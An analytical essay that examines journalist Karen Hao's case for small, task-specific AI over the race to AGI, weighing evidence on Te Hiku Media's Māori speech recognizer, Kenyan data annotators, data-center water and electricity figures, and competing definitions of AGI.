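# Karen Hao's case for task-specific AI models instead of the race to AGI

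## What Hao proposes and what she means by task-specific AI

Karen Hao is an American journalist who argues that society should stop building ever larger general AI systems and instead build small systems for defined problems. The Whiting Foundation's *Karen Hao* records that she studied mechanical engineering at MIT. She began reporting on AI in 2018. In 2019 she spent three days inside OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT, and became the first journalist to profile it. Her book *Empire of AI* came out in 2025.

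Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs that find statistical patterns in data. During training, the program adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs fit the examples. *Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. A *task-specific model* does one defined job, such as transcribing one language. A *general-purpose model*, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is trained on very broad data and used for many tasks. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, a university lab may have enough computing power to build a model that spots one kind of bone abnormality in X-rays, while large models are trained on billions of images, videos and articles.

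*Scaling* means improving models by increasing their size, training data and compute. Scaling proponents, the researchers and companies who think this is the best route to useful AI, often also aim to build *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. Definitions of AGI differ, and OpenAI's is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Data annotation* is the human work of labeling, sorting or grading material used to train or filter models. *Fine-tuning* adapts a finished model to a narrower job by training it further on a smaller set of data. Developers can do this most freely with an *open-weight model*, one whose parameters anyone can download and run.

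Hao opposes one approach to AI rather than AI as such. In Democracy Now!'s *Karen Hao on How AI Colonialism Is Threatening the World* (2025), she describes her target as "the scale-at-all-costs approach that Silicon Valley has taken". In the epilogue of her book, which Dessewffy quotes in the review *Too early to tell*, she rejects the idea that broad benefit from AI requires "the complete capitulation of our privacy, our agency, and our worth". She describes her alternative most clearly in interviews. In Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*, she says that she is "really bullish" about specialized models for particular social problems and that AI should support people rather than replace them. She told the AI Now Institute, a research group that interviewed her before the February 2026 AI summit in India, that the people who will use a model, or have it used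 on them, should take part in developing it. She came closest to a definition in a March 2026 talk, covered in MIT News' *What’s the right path for AI?*, where she described a "small, task-specific AI model tackling a well-scoped problem" of a kind that suits computation, trained on curated data about only that problem.

Hao explained the difference to The Intercept (2026) by comparing the word "AI" to "transportation", which covers everything from a bicycle to a rocket. Both carry a traveler from one point to another, but they use very different amounts of resources. People campaign for more public transit rather than for "more transportation" in general. Hao accuses technology companies of advertising the benefits of the bicycle while building the rocket.

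Hao's complaint about vocabulary seems right. But a bicycle can't reach orbit, so her comparison supports task-specific AI only if task-specific models can do most of what people want from AI.

### The argument in four premises

Hao does not set her case out as a formal argument, but it comes apart into four claims:

1. Large general models impose heavy costs on workers and places. (Her cases include annotators in Kenya and a proposed data center in Chile.)
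2. They concentrate power in a few companies, which she likens to colonial empires.
3. Small, specialized systems can supply the benefits.
4. The direction of AI development is a choice.

Hao's argument depends mostly on her claim that small systems can provide the benefits people want. A reader who accepted everything she says about harm and power but doubted this claim would naturally favor better pay for annotators, cleaner electricity, antitrust suits or public ownership, all of which leave the large models running. The harms are pointless only if people can get what they want in less harmful ways, which is what Hao means when she says, in the MIT News account, "This scale is unnecessary."

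Hao's claims vary in strength. The modest claim is that some small systems bring large benefits, and her usual example, the protein-structure system AlphaFold, might be enough to establish it. But she also told The Intercept that society could have "the benefits of AI without any of the costs" by changing which systems it designs. This far more ambitious claim implies that narrow tools could replace whatever is valuable in general models, including help with writing or programming, and a list of successful narrow tools cannot prove that. Her conclusion needs something close to the ambitious claim, since she asks for a shift away from large models, not just more money for small ones.

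The premise about choice is also open to question. Companies clearly decide what to build, but it is less clear that anyone could now decide otherwise. Dessewffy reads *Empire of AI* as a history in which scaling began as a series of decisions and then became a constraint, and doubts that regulation and institutional will can overcome the interests Hao describes so well. Hao replies by pointing to resistance that has worked. She told Cadwalladr (2026), in *‘It’s not progress, and we can stop it’*, that protests had stalled more than $100 billion worth of US data center projects in 2025. If so, communities can slow scaling down, but the money would not necessarily go to small models instead.

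### Small, specialized, community-governed

Hao tends to ask together for AI systems to be small, specialized, and governed by the communities they serve. A system can have any one of these traits without the others.

In an interview with Democracy Now!, Hao cites DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, as proof that capable AI does not need enormous resources, since its developer put the cost of training at around $6 million. DeepSeek is a general-purpose model, however, and no community of users governs it, so it supports her case against waste but not her case for narrow tools.

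Specialized projects without community control are just as easy to find. The language-learning company Duolingo sought recordings from Māori speakers in New Zealand to build teaching tools for their language. The purpose was narrow, but leaders of the Māori radio station Te Hiku Media objected strongly because a company would be selling the language back to the people who had lost it.

The nearest thing to open governance at large scale is BLOOM, a general language model that an international research consortium built under the guidance of the company Hugging Face. Brodsky writes in *Cracking the ‘Empire of AI’* that the consortium documented every data source and invited community audits. Outside audits are weaker than user control, but BLOOM shows that a large, general model can be open to inspection.

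The distinction matters because these properties address different complaints. Smaller models use less electricity and water and fewer chips, while community control addresses consent and power. Specialization alone achieves neither, but it makes both easier because a model with one job can work with less data and its developers can tell whom to consult. For example, a hospital could use only small, single-purpose tools and still buy them from a company that underpays the people who label the scans.

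### Te Hiku Media's speech recognizer

Hao keeps returning to Te Hiku's system because it has all three properties. She first described it in the Pulitzer Center's *A New Vision of Artificial Intelligence for the People* (2022), a story she wrote for MIT Technology Review.

Te Hiku broadcasts from Kaitaia, in the far north of New Zealand. Colonial schools had punished children for speaking te reo Māori, the Māori language, and after Māori communities broke up as people moved to the cities, the share of Māori who spoke it fell from 90 to 12 percent within a generation. Over two decades the station had built up an archive of recordings, including speakers born in the late 19th century, and it wanted learners to hear them. Lee reports in *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language* that the station consulted elders in 2013 and they agreed to online access.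 Te Hiku built its own platform because Facebook's and YouTube's terms would have given those companies rights over the material.

In 2016 the station decided to add transcripts in which a learner could look up each word. Few people knew the language well enough to transcribe old speakers by ear, and software could do it only after being trained on recordings that had already been transcribed. So the team wrote sentences that covered the sounds of the language and asked people to read them aloud, which even beginners could do. Te Hiku explained what the audio was for, promised that speakers would still own it, and offered $5,000 to the community group that sent in the most recordings. In ten days about 2,500 people made roughly 200,000 recordings, or 310 hours of speech matched to text.

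With these data the team adapted an existing open-source speech model from the Mozilla Foundation. Hao's Pulitzer Center story puts the accuracy of the first version at 86 percent. The team's own account is different. Leoni, Steven and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies*, report a fall in word error rate from 27 to 10 percent. The standard formula for that rate is

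$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N},$$

where $S$, $D$ and $I$ count the words that the system gets wrong, leaves out or wrongly inserts, and $N$ is the number of words in the correct transcript. An error rate of 27 percent corresponds to roughly 73 percent accuracy, well short of 86. Perhaps the two figures come from different test recordings or different measures; neither Hao nor the team explains the gap. Lee, who writes for the chipmaker Nvidia, a supplier to the project, gives 92 percent for Māori and 82 percent for speech that mixes Māori and English.

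The improvement complicates Hao's claim on Democracy Now! that "only a couple hundred hours" of audio was enough for a speech recognition model that performed well. That figure describes the first version. By 2024, Leoni and colleagues write, the training data had grown from about 400 hours to 5,000, and the team had moved to a newer design in Nvidia's software. So Te Hiku did some scaling too, though 5,000 hours of speech is tiny compared with the training data of a general-purpose model. The station controls its data and makes its own decisions, but it relies on Nvidia for tools, including the software and the eight data center chips it uses for training.

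The team's decision to hold back one version of its model is the clearest example of community control in practice. In the far north, native speakers often pronounce "wh" as "h", so that *whakarongo*, "to listen", sounds like *hakarongo*. Earlier versions had spelled such words correctly. The new one had a better error rate but sometimes turned *whakamua*, "forward", into *haka mua*, which is gibberish. The language specialists refused to accept this in exchange for a better score, because the station answers to five northern tribes and the software was failing on their way of speaking. The engineers suspected that 930 extra hours of English had caused the errors. They added about 90 hours rich in regional Māori speech and more than 500 hours of synthetic recordings that switch between languages, and released the model once it spelled these words correctly again.

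Te Hiku also wrote a license for its data, based on the Māori principle of *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship. Outside organizations get access only if they respect Māori values, use the data only in ways speakers consented to, and pass any benefits back to Māori. When Hao reported on the license in 2022, no other organization had used it, and it was unclear whether anyone could enforce it.

Other communities may not be able to copy all this. The team could borrow tools made for English because te reo has a similar alphabet, sounds and word construction, and the Māori are a fairly large people. Jason Edward Lewis, who co-organizes the Indigenous AI Network, told Hao that most communities are too small for such "happy accidents". Makah, a language of the Pacific Northwest, has around a dozen remaining speakers and expresses whole sentences in single words, so existing methods may not work on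 it at all. But a researcher who started from the te reo data reached roughly 70 percent accuracy for a related Cook Islands language with only tens of hours of recordings.

Hao sees the same spirit in Deep Learning Indaba, which brings together Africa's machine learning researchers, and in Masakhane, a research community for African languages. In the AI Now Institute interview, she advises countries other than the United States and China to start with the problems they need to solve, as these groups did, and only then ask what kind of AI would help.

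### Climate Change AI and the energy use of a building

Her other regular example is Climate Change AI, a nonprofit that documents ways to use machine learning against climate change. The uses she lists include steadying electricity grids, running supply chains better and lowering energy demand in buildings.

The building case shows what "well-scoped" means. A typical system uses past meter readings, the weather forecast, the hour and the day of the week to predict how much electricity the building will draw over the next day. The operator can then cool the offices before the afternoon peak, or shift some of the load to hours when wind and solar power are plentiful. The output is a short series of numbers that the operator can check against the next day's meter readings, and the task doesn't require a general-purpose model.

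Hao goes further, saying of the group's examples that "none of them have anything to do with large-scale AI models". This is her own description of the group's work, and she cites no publication for it. It fits the building case well but is less obviously true of extreme-weather forecasting, which she also mentioned at MIT, because developers train some AI weather models on decades of global records. Such a model would still be specialized, but it might not be small.

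### What the proposal leaves open

Hao sets no limit on the parameters, chips or electricity a model may use. She told Democracy Now! that researchers once trained models on a powerful laptop, that rich university labs used perhaps a dozen chips and Google a couple of hundred, and that companies now use hundreds of thousands for a single model. She clearly accepts the smallest of these scales and rejects the largest, but a regulator or funder would have to choose a limit between them.

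She is also vague about what should happen to the general models that already exist. She told The Intercept that she hopes public pressure will make the companies "downsize away from empires" into ordinary businesses, which sounds like less than a ban. The remedies that Dessewffy collects from the book are money for independent research, disclosure of training data, stronger labor protections, and outside evaluation of corporate models. Several of these also make sense only if the corporate models continue to exist. Dessewffy calls the proposals more a moral compass than a program of action, and asks under what conditions small alternatives could ever become a real counterweight. Hao addresses that question only indirectly.

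It is unclear whether a fine-tuned general model counts as task-specific in Hao's sense. Suppose a clinic downloads an open-weight general model and fine-tunes it to summarize patient notes. The result is specialized, may be cheap to run, and is under the clinic's control, but it exists only because somebody else first paid for the large training run. Hao describes a task-specific model as having curated data that concern only the problem at hand, which seems to exclude the clinic's model, even though it seems to offer the benefits she wants.

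## The labor and environmental case against large general models

Hao's objection to such large training runs begins with their training data. OpenAI trained GPT-3, ChatGPT's predecessor, on hundreds of billions of words copied from the internet, and a model trained that way can produce abuse as fluently as any other text. Nobody could realistically have removed the worst passages first. Perrigo (2023) writes in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* that a team of hundreds would have needed decades to read the collection.

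OpenAI built a filter, a separate program that learns from passages people have labeled as violent, sexual or hateful. It then checks the chatbot's answers before a user sees them. The company could also use it to clean the training data of later models. In *Empire of AI*, a Democracy Now! interview from June 2025, Hao says that a chatbot that spewed hate speech at millions of users would not have been commercially viable.

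### Sama's workers in Kenya

In November 2021, OpenAI began sending tens of thousands of passages to Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing company with offices in Nairobi. Three teams, with a few dozen workers in all, covered sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Workers had to read each passage closely enough to classify it in detail, deciding whether it was sexual, whether the sex was abusive, and whether the abuse involved a child. Some passages came from the internet, and OpenAI had prompted its own models to write others so that the filter would learn from a wider range of disturbing text.

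Mophat Okinyi worked on the sexual content team. *Decolonizing the Future* (Hendrix, 2025), an interview with Hao about her book, gives his quota as 15,000 pieces of content a month. That is about 680 per working day, which fits the figure of up to 700 a day that Okinyi gave in *It’s destroyed me completely* (Rowe, 2023). Other workers told Perrigo that they had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama put the number at 70. Part of the gap may be because passages grew from a sentence or two to five or six paragraphs, and because Okinyi was a quality analyst, a senior labeler who checked other people's work.

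Hao usually says the workers earned $2 an hour. Perrigo, drawing on payslips and interviews, reported pay of between $1.32 and $2 an hour after tax, while Sama claimed a range of $1.46 to $3.74. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was then $1.52 an hour. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 for each hour of work, which Sama said also covered its buildings, managers and benefits.

Okinyi described what the job did to him in The Wall Street Journal's *The Hidden Workforce That Helped Filter Violence and Abuse Out of ChatGPT* (2023), a podcast based on Hao's reporting. Sama provided counselors, who asked him how his day had been. He had recently married a neighbor and doted on her young daughter, but he didn't tell his wife what he was reading. He began to avoid the girl because she reminded him of the texts, and he lost his feeling for his wife. One evening he came home to find that his wife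 had left with the child, and she told him that he had changed.

These accounts come from only a handful of workers, and Sama disputes parts of them. It told Perrigo that licensed therapists were available at any time. But the workers' accounts agree closely, and months of this reading very likely did some harm.

OpenAI replied that classifying harmful material was "a necessary step" in keeping it out of training data and answers. It said Sama was responsible for pay and counseling, and that it had understood workers could refuse the material without penalty. It also told The Wall Street Journal that such work should be done "humanely and willingly", and that it had not known how little of its fee reached the workers.

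The labeling was plausibly necessary, but that does not explain the wage. The contracts were worth about $200,000, which covers 16,000 hours at $12.50 an hour. Paying the workers another $8 an hour would have cost $128,000, and by early 2023 OpenAI was discussing a $29 billion valuation. It could have built the same general-purpose model and paid its labelers several times as much. Better pay would not have stopped the nightmares. When Sama canceled the contracts early, after a dispute over illegal images, most of the team moved to jobs without the monthly bonus of about $70 for explicit content, and some lost their jobs.

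### Data annotation in 2025 and 2026

Sama stopped moderating content in March 2023 and moved to labeling data for clients in fields such as self-driving cars, retail and farming. Fairwork (2025), a research project at the University of Oxford, gave Sama's operations in Kenya and Uganda 3 points out of 10 for working conditions, down from 5 in 2023. The researchers interviewed 32 workers, but Sama did not let them visit its offices or survey the whole staff. A missing point means that they lacked evidence of good practice, not necessarily that they found bad practice.

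Fairwork confirmed that Sama pays above the legal minimum. In August 2025 Sama raised its lowest Kenyan salary to 30,805 shillings a month, about $238. The most junior workers who read texts for OpenAI earned almost the same in 2021, with a basic salary of $170 and a $70 bonus. Fairwork judges the new salary too low to live on, because Sama's calculation leaves out food for dependents. The company offers no permanent contracts, even to people who have worked there for years.

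Other employers may be worse. In BehanBox's *Data Work Under Big Tech Is a Form of Modern Slavery* (2026), a worker who had moved on from Sama describes monthly contracts, pay of 24,000 shillings or less, and no medical cover.

Data workers also still encounter disturbing material. A February 2026 entry in the AI Incident Database concerns Sama staff in Kenya who reviewed intimate footage from Meta's AI glasses. Meta ended the contract, and Sama laid off more than 1,000 people, according to Lawyers, Guns & Money's *AI and the Exploitation of Kenyan Workers* (2026). Workers on Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, told Business Insider that they had come across AI-generated child sexual abuse material (*Behind Grok's Sexy Settings, Workers Review Explicit and Disturbing Content*).

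### Does generality cause the harm to workers?

Hao's earlier reporting is the best evidence that badly paid annotation does not depend on general-purpose models. In MIT Technology Review's *How the AI Industry Profits from Catastrophe* (2022), she and Andrea Paola Hernández trace the boom in data labeling to self-driving cars. A driving system is task-specific, though not small. From 2017, carmakers wanted every vehicle, pedestrian and trash can labeled in every frame of video, with at least 99 percent accuracy. Venezuela's economy was collapsing at the same time. By mid-2018 an estimated 200,000 Venezuelans had registered with two labeling platforms, where they made up three-quarters of the workforce.

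The story describes Oskarina Fuentes Anaya, a Venezuelan who had studied for a career in oil and now works from Colombia, labeling data for the platform Appen. She once averaged $70 a week, but later earned $6 to $8 in some weeks, less than the $10 minimum for a withdrawal. She sleeps with an alarm that wakes her when a task appears, and she stopped taking walks on weekdays after missing a $100 task while on one. The labeling company Scale AI, which owns the rival platform Remotasks, says Venezuelans there earn an average of a little over 90 cents an hour. Hernández tried Remotasks and earned 11 cents in two hours.

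Besides the work for cars, Fuentes sorted photographs of products into jewelry, clothing and bags, which is also a narrow task, and did some content moderation. Florian Alexander Schmidt, who studies the industry, told the two reporters that the phenomenon needs "a mixture of poverty and good infrastructure". Neither condition depends on what the labels are for. The Wall Street Journal reports that one team at Sama went straight from marking cars and traffic signs to reading text for OpenAI.

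Generality better explains the trauma. A chatbot can write about anything, so its filter needs examples of everything the company wants to forbid. Hao says in the podcast that researchers expect to keep updating such filters as users find new abuses. A program that transcribes te reo Māori or predicts a building's electricity use needs no such filter.

Even here, the distinction between task-specific and general models is less clear than Hao's argument needs, because OpenAI's filter was itself task-specific. Social media companies had built similar detectors before, and Sama's moderators for Facebook viewed executions and child abuse for as little as $1.50 an hour. Hao could answer that her alternative includes consent, as at Te Hiku, but a company could also seek consent and pay people properly when building a large model.

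### Water: the Cerrillos calculation

Cerrillos is a municipality of about 88,000 people in greater Santiago, Chile. Google proposed a data center there in 2019, and residents fought it during a long drought. Google's filing put the water use at 169 liters a second. A year has 31,536,000 seconds, so

$$169 \times 31{,}536{,}000 = 5{,}329{,}584{,}000 \text{ liters a year.}$$

Hao divided this by the amount that residents had used in 2019, which she took to be 5,097,946 liters:

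$$\frac{5{,}329{,}584{,}000}{5{,}097{,}946} \approx 1{,}045.$$

*Empire of AI* therefore claims that the data center could use more than a thousand times as much water as the whole population. Hao repeated the claim in interviews, including with Democracy Now! and Hendrix.

The blogger Masley (2025), in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use*, pointed out that her figure would leave each resident with less than 0.2 liters a day, too little to survive on. The local water agency had given its figures in cubic meters, and a cubic meter is 1,000 liters. Hao had found the number odd before publication. Her reply to Masley explains that a Chilean colleague asked the agency about the units and got no answer, so they relied on local journalists who vouched for it. In December Hao (2025) published the corrected calculation:

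$$\frac{5{,}329{,}584{,}000}{5{,}097{,}946{,}720} \approx 1.045.$$

The data center could have used about 4.5 percent more water than the residents, and the book now says only that it could use more than they do.

Masley also objects to the 169 liters, arguing that this is the most Google could draw and that companies ask for enough to cover the hottest day with every server running. Google's data centers in The Dalles, Oregon, had permission for about the same amount and used roughly a fifth of it. From this he estimates that Cerrillos would use a million gallons, or 3.8 million liters, a day. He makes an arithmetic error of his own when he gives the yearly total as 1.767 billion liters, since 3.8 million times 365 is 1.387 billion, though the error works against his case. He also prefers to compare the data center with the whole water system, which serves about 650,000 people and sells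 some 54 billion liters a year.

| Estimate | Liters a year | Compared with Cerrillos residents' use | Compared with the water system's sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's maximum | 5.33 billion | 105 percent | 9.8 percent |
| Masley's estimate, arithmetic corrected | 1.39 billion | 27 percent | 2.6 percent |

Hao keeps the maximum for two reasons. Scientists have not agreed on how far to discount the figure for a data center that does not yet exist, so any discount would be speculation. Companies can also ask for more later, as Amazon did when it applied to raise the limit at three existing data centers in Aragon, Spain, by 48 percent, citing hotter weather.

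Her first reason justifies the words "could use", but a reader who sees only the maximum will probably take it for a forecast. The Amazon case is more interesting, because a company has little reason to request more water if it never comes near its limit. Masley's estimate rests on a single comparison site. I think the book should include both rows of the table, and the project's water use would matter in a drought under either one.

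Google halted its Cerrillos data center project in 2024, after a court told it to reconsider the effects of climate change on the aquifer, WIRED reports. Google had proposed the data center three years before ChatGPT came out. The project is therefore evidence about how large technology companies treat local water, and only indirectly about general-purpose AI.

### Withdrawal and consumption

Hao's second correction concerns a worldwide projection. Water *withdrawal* is all the water taken from a source, including any that is later returned. *Consumption* is the part that is not returned, mostly because it evaporates. For example, a power plant that returns most of its cooling water to the river withdraws a lot but consumes little.

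Researchers at the University of California, Riverside, projected that AI would withdraw 4.2 to 6.6 billion cubic meters of water in 2027 (1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons). They expected about 9 percent of it, or 0.38 to 0.60 billion cubic meters, to evaporate. *Empire of AI* originally gave the withdrawal figure as the amount AI could "consume", right after a sentence about drinking water. Hao changed the verb to "use", described the water as predominantly fresh, and added that much of the footprint comes from generating electricity.

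The corrected sentence is accurate, but it still leads with the number that matters less for most local water supplies. Masley calculates that only about 3 percent of the projected withdrawal would be drinking water used at data centers. Energy researcher Jonathan Koomey told WIRED that he increasingly doubts whether water used at power plants should be counted, since people rarely count it for other industries.

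Global totals are a poor guide to harm. Fengqi You, who studies energy systems at Cornell University, sees no nationwide crisis in the United States but expects "a big problem" where water is already short. Hao makes a similar point, citing a Bloomberg analysis that found two-thirds of new data centers were in water-scarce areas. Operators can save water by cooling with electricity instead, but this raises their power bills and usually their emissions.

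### Electricity: one request and a few billion

Task-specific models have their clearest advantage in electricity use. In *Power Hungry Processing* (2024), Luccioni, Jernite and Strubell ran 88 models on ten kinds of task and measured the energy each needed for 1,000 uses. Sorting film reviews into positive and negative took a general generative model around 30 times as much energy as a model fine-tuned for that job. General models used more energy even than specialized models with a similar number of parameters.

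The models in that study are now old and small by current standards, but a 2025 report by UNESCO and University College London supports the same conclusion. It estimates that smaller models suited to the task, shorter prompts and compression could cut energy use by up to 90 percent.

The companies report small figures for a single request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in 2025 that an average ChatGPT query used 0.34 watt-hours of electricity and a fifteenth of a teaspoon of water. Google gave 0.24 watt-hours for the median text prompt to its Gemini app. As WIRED notes, Altman did not define an average query or say whether the figure included training. A median is also a poor guide to the most energy-intensive requests, such as programming jobs that run for hours.

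Small numbers grow quickly at this scale. OpenAI reported 2.5 billion prompts a day in mid-2025, and

$$0.34 \text{ Wh} \times 2.5 \text{ billion} = 850 \text{ megawatt-hours a day.}$$

Over a year that is about 310 gigawatt-hours, roughly what 30,000 American homes use. The International Energy Agency estimated that the world's data centers used 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, about 1.5 percent of all electricity. By Altman's figure, ChatGPT's text prompts would account for less than 0.1 percent of the data center total. The rest includes training, images and video, and much ordinary computing, such as storage, search and streaming, that doesn't depend on chatbots.

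Hao is mainly concerned with growth, and the agency's forecast partly supports her. It expected data centers to use about 945 terawatt-hours by 2030, an increase of 530. Citing the consultancy McKinsey, Hao told Democracy Now! that the expansion would add two to six times California's annual energy use within five years. California uses around 250 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, so if she meant electricity, the agency's forecast increase is near the bottom of her range.

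She also cites Altman's wish for 250 gigawatts of data centers by 2033. In Scientific American, she compared that figure with New York City's average demand of 5.5 gigawatts. Running nonstop, the data centers would use 2,190 terawatt-hours a year, more than five times what all data centers used in 2024. But the estimated price is $10 trillion, and Hao doubts that Altman can raise the money.

### What a switch to task-specific models would change

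The electricity saved by switching to narrow models depends on how much of the work they could take over. If a share $s$ of AI's energy goes to jobs that a specialized model could do with a thirtieth of the energy, moving those jobs would cut the total by $\frac{29}{30}s$. That is a saving of 48 percent if $s$ is a half, but under 10 percent if $s$ is a tenth. The factor of 30 comes from the film-review result, which does not measure $s$.

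Less computing would mean fewer data centers and less water for cooling. But a server in a drought area needs cooling whatever model it runs, so where companies build and how much water local authorities let them use would matter as much as before.

Fewer chatbots would reduce the need for annotators to read about rape and suicide so that filters can recognize such content. But short contracts and low wages would remain wherever a company can buy labels from people with no better choice. The Kenyan workers seem to hold a similar view. In 2023 Okinyi and three others petitioned for an investigation into their conditions, and he and his colleagues asked Kenya's parliament to regulate the industry and protect its workers. He told The Wall Street Journal that he was proud of having helped make ChatGPT safe, but he questioned whether the work had been worth what he got for it.

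## Control over AI and the goal of AGI

Hao sees the Kenyan labeling contracts and the fight over water in Cerrillos as parts of one system, which she calls an empire. In a passage of her book that the Whiting Foundation reprints, she writes that European empires seized resources, exploited the people they subjugated, claimed to bring modernity, and pointed to rival empires to justify this. She first applied the word to the AI industry as a whole, but in the book she applies it to each leading company separately because, as she told Hendrix, every empire justified itself by claiming to be better than the others.

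### The empire analogy

The first of the four parallels Hao described to The Intercept is the taking of resources. AI companies train models on writers' work without paying or crediting them, and on photographs that people uploaded to sites such as Flickr. (The Intercept is suing OpenAI over copyright.) Unlike people whose land is conquered, a photographer whose picture goes into a training set still has the picture. The harm comes later, if the photographer loses customers to the model or a company charges for something made from the data. Keoni Mahelona and Peter-Lucas Jones, who run Te Hiku Media, fear this harm. Hao told the AI Now Institute that they compare it to colonists taking Māori land and then trying to sell it back.

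Hao bases her parallel with colonial labor on data annotation in Kenya and Venezuela. She asks why OpenAI gives researchers million-dollar pay packages but values Okinyi's work at $2 an hour, and she finds no reason except a belief in hierarchy. An economist would answer that companies compete fiercely for a few researchers and can find labelers wherever jobs are scarce. Dessewffy similarly objects that global capitalism had made the world unequal before the AI industry arrived. This objection weakens the analogy less than it seems to, because colonial trading companies also profited from divisions that existed before they arrived.

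Hao also accuses the companies of controlling what the public can learn about AI. She says that most AI researchers work for them or take their money, and that research that reveals inconvenient truths is "actively censored". Her book dwells on the dispute over *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about the risks of large language models. Timnit Gebru, one of its authors, left Google in 2020 after managers told her to withdraw the paper or take her name off it. She says Google fired her, while Google says she resigned. Dependence on company resources is easier to document than censorship. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul et al., 2025) points out that even top universities have a fraction of the computing power of many corporations, which gives industry an advantage in setting the field's goals. But two of that paper's sixteen authors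 work at Google, and a leading machine learning conference published it, so the companies don't suppress all criticism.

The last parallel is the civilizing mission. OpenAI began as the good alternative to Google, and Silicon Valley now casts China as what Hao calls the "evil empire". The companies claim that cancer and poverty will disappear if the good empire wins, and that the result will be tyranny or extinction if the other one does. This is probably her strongest parallel, because the companies make these claims in public. Still, a company that profits from warning about China can be right about it.

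Hao's main historical example is the British East India Company, which started as a trader, gained economic and then political leverage in India, and ruled there with the Crown's backing until the state took over. She sees OpenAI's deals with foreign governments as an early stage of the same process. The comparison leaves out force, though the East India Company had an army and collected taxes. Hao partly acknowledges this. In a talk covered in the University of Virginia's *Where the 'Empire of AI' is Leading Us*, she said that AI companies "are not engaged in the same overt violence and brutality". At other times she seems to forget this concession, as when she told Hendrix that most of the world "now doesn't necessarily have rights anymore". That claim is hard to reconcile with the fact that a Chilean court made Google reconsider the Cerrillos project.

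Dessewffy finds even the East India comparison sketchy and wonders whether "empire" is just a more dramatic name for digital capitalism. Deck (2025) notes in *The True Threat of OpenAI* that Google, Meta and Amazon chased growth around the world for two decades, sometimes with terrible results, and that Hao spends little time on them. This is a problem for her proposal as well as her history, because if companies behaved this way before they built large AI models, switching to smaller models may not stop them.

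Sam Altman's public response did not address Hao's argument. He declined to speak to her for the book, and OpenAI withdrew an invitation for her to interview its staff. Shortly before publication, he wrote on X that the company had taken part in only two books, both by other journalists. He added that no book would get everything right, "especially when some people are so intent on twisting things". The post did not mention Hao by name or identify any error.

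### AGI as a goal

Hao thinks AGI works well as a mission because nobody has to define it. Scientists do not agree on what human intelligence is, so there is no accepted test for whether a machine has matched it, and companies can describe AGI differently to each audience. She told The Intercept that Altman offers consumers a wonderful digital assistant and tells Congress that AGI will cure cancer. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft reportedly defined AGI as a system that could generate $100 billion. (Hao said revenue, but the report that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues quote said profits, a much higher bar.) A goal this vague can justify almost any amount of spending, because the company can always say it needs another data center.

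Hao thinks some people in the industry are not just selling AGI but sincerely expect it to bring a kind of heaven. She calls their movements "quasi-religious" because she sees no scientific basis for the belief. As evidence, she cites a 2025 survey in which about three-quarters of AI researchers doubted that the field was on the path to AGI. But the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which ran the survey, asked the narrower question of whether scaling up current approaches would lead to AGI. The responses, from early 2025, are also old for this field. Dessewffy complains that the book never properly assesses whether AGI is technically plausible, so that anyone who takes it seriously looks either naïve or manipulative.

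Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make a more careful case, which does not depend on AGI being impossible. They describe six traps:

- People who use the term seem to agree on a goal when they don't.
- Vague concepts make for bad experiments, because a claim that a model has "imagination" is hard to refute.
- Definitions that look purely technical hide choices about what is worth having.
- Money, fashion or luck can select a goal that has little else to recommend it. OpenAI's emphasis on economically valuable work is one of their examples.
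- The promise of generality lets developers put off deciding what a system is for, which the paper calls "generality debt".
- Affected communities and experts in other fields get little say.

They recommend pursuing many specific goals, having a wider range of people choose them, and dividing computing power more evenly among those people. Te Hiku's language specialists could set aside a better error rate because they knew whose speech the model had to transcribe. It would be much harder to set aside a benchmark result for a system meant to do everything.

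Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also consider the reply that researchers only need a better definition of AGI. They concede that a better definition might avoid some of the traps. But they think a field this varied shouldn't have a single vision, and people like AGI as a goal largely because it unites the field behind one.

Two co-founders of Google DeepMind have since defined AGI and estimated when it will arrive. Demis Hassabis defines it as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026) reports that he expects it within two to three years. He has proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Shane Legg defines "Minimal AGI" as a system that can do at least the kinds of thinking people typically can. In November 2026 he put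 the chance of reaching it before 2028 at more than half, and provisionally at 65 percent, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*.

Hassabis's test answers the complaint that nobody could recognize AGI. But almost no human could pass it, while ordinary people meet Legg's standard by definition. Two founders of the same company therefore use "AGI" to mean very different machines, which supports the paper's point about false agreement. Neither definition is a reason for the field to pursue such a system rather than work on curing particular diseases or improving crops.

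The forecasts are a bigger problem for Hao than for the paper. If Hassabis and Legg are even roughly right, AGI is more than a story that helps companies raise money, and a few companies may soon control something far more powerful than today's chatbots. That would make her worry about power more urgent and her confidence that nobody needs such systems harder to defend.

### Users, open weights and China

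Defenders of general-purpose models reply that the technology also spreads power. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reports 1.2 billion weekly users, and a chatbot can give some of them help they could not have afforded from a tutor or a lawyer. But the help is uneven. In the book, Hao argues that only a few languages have enough speakers and online text to train large language models, which pushes speakers of other languages toward English. Users can stop using a model, but they have no vote on what data it learns from or where the next data center goes.

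Open-weight models give companies some control, because a company that has downloaded one can keep using it even if the developer changes its terms. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), a congressional report cites Airbnb and DoorDash as examples of American firms that use Chinese open-weight models, which are cheap and easy to customize. The developer still decides what to train next and whether to release it.

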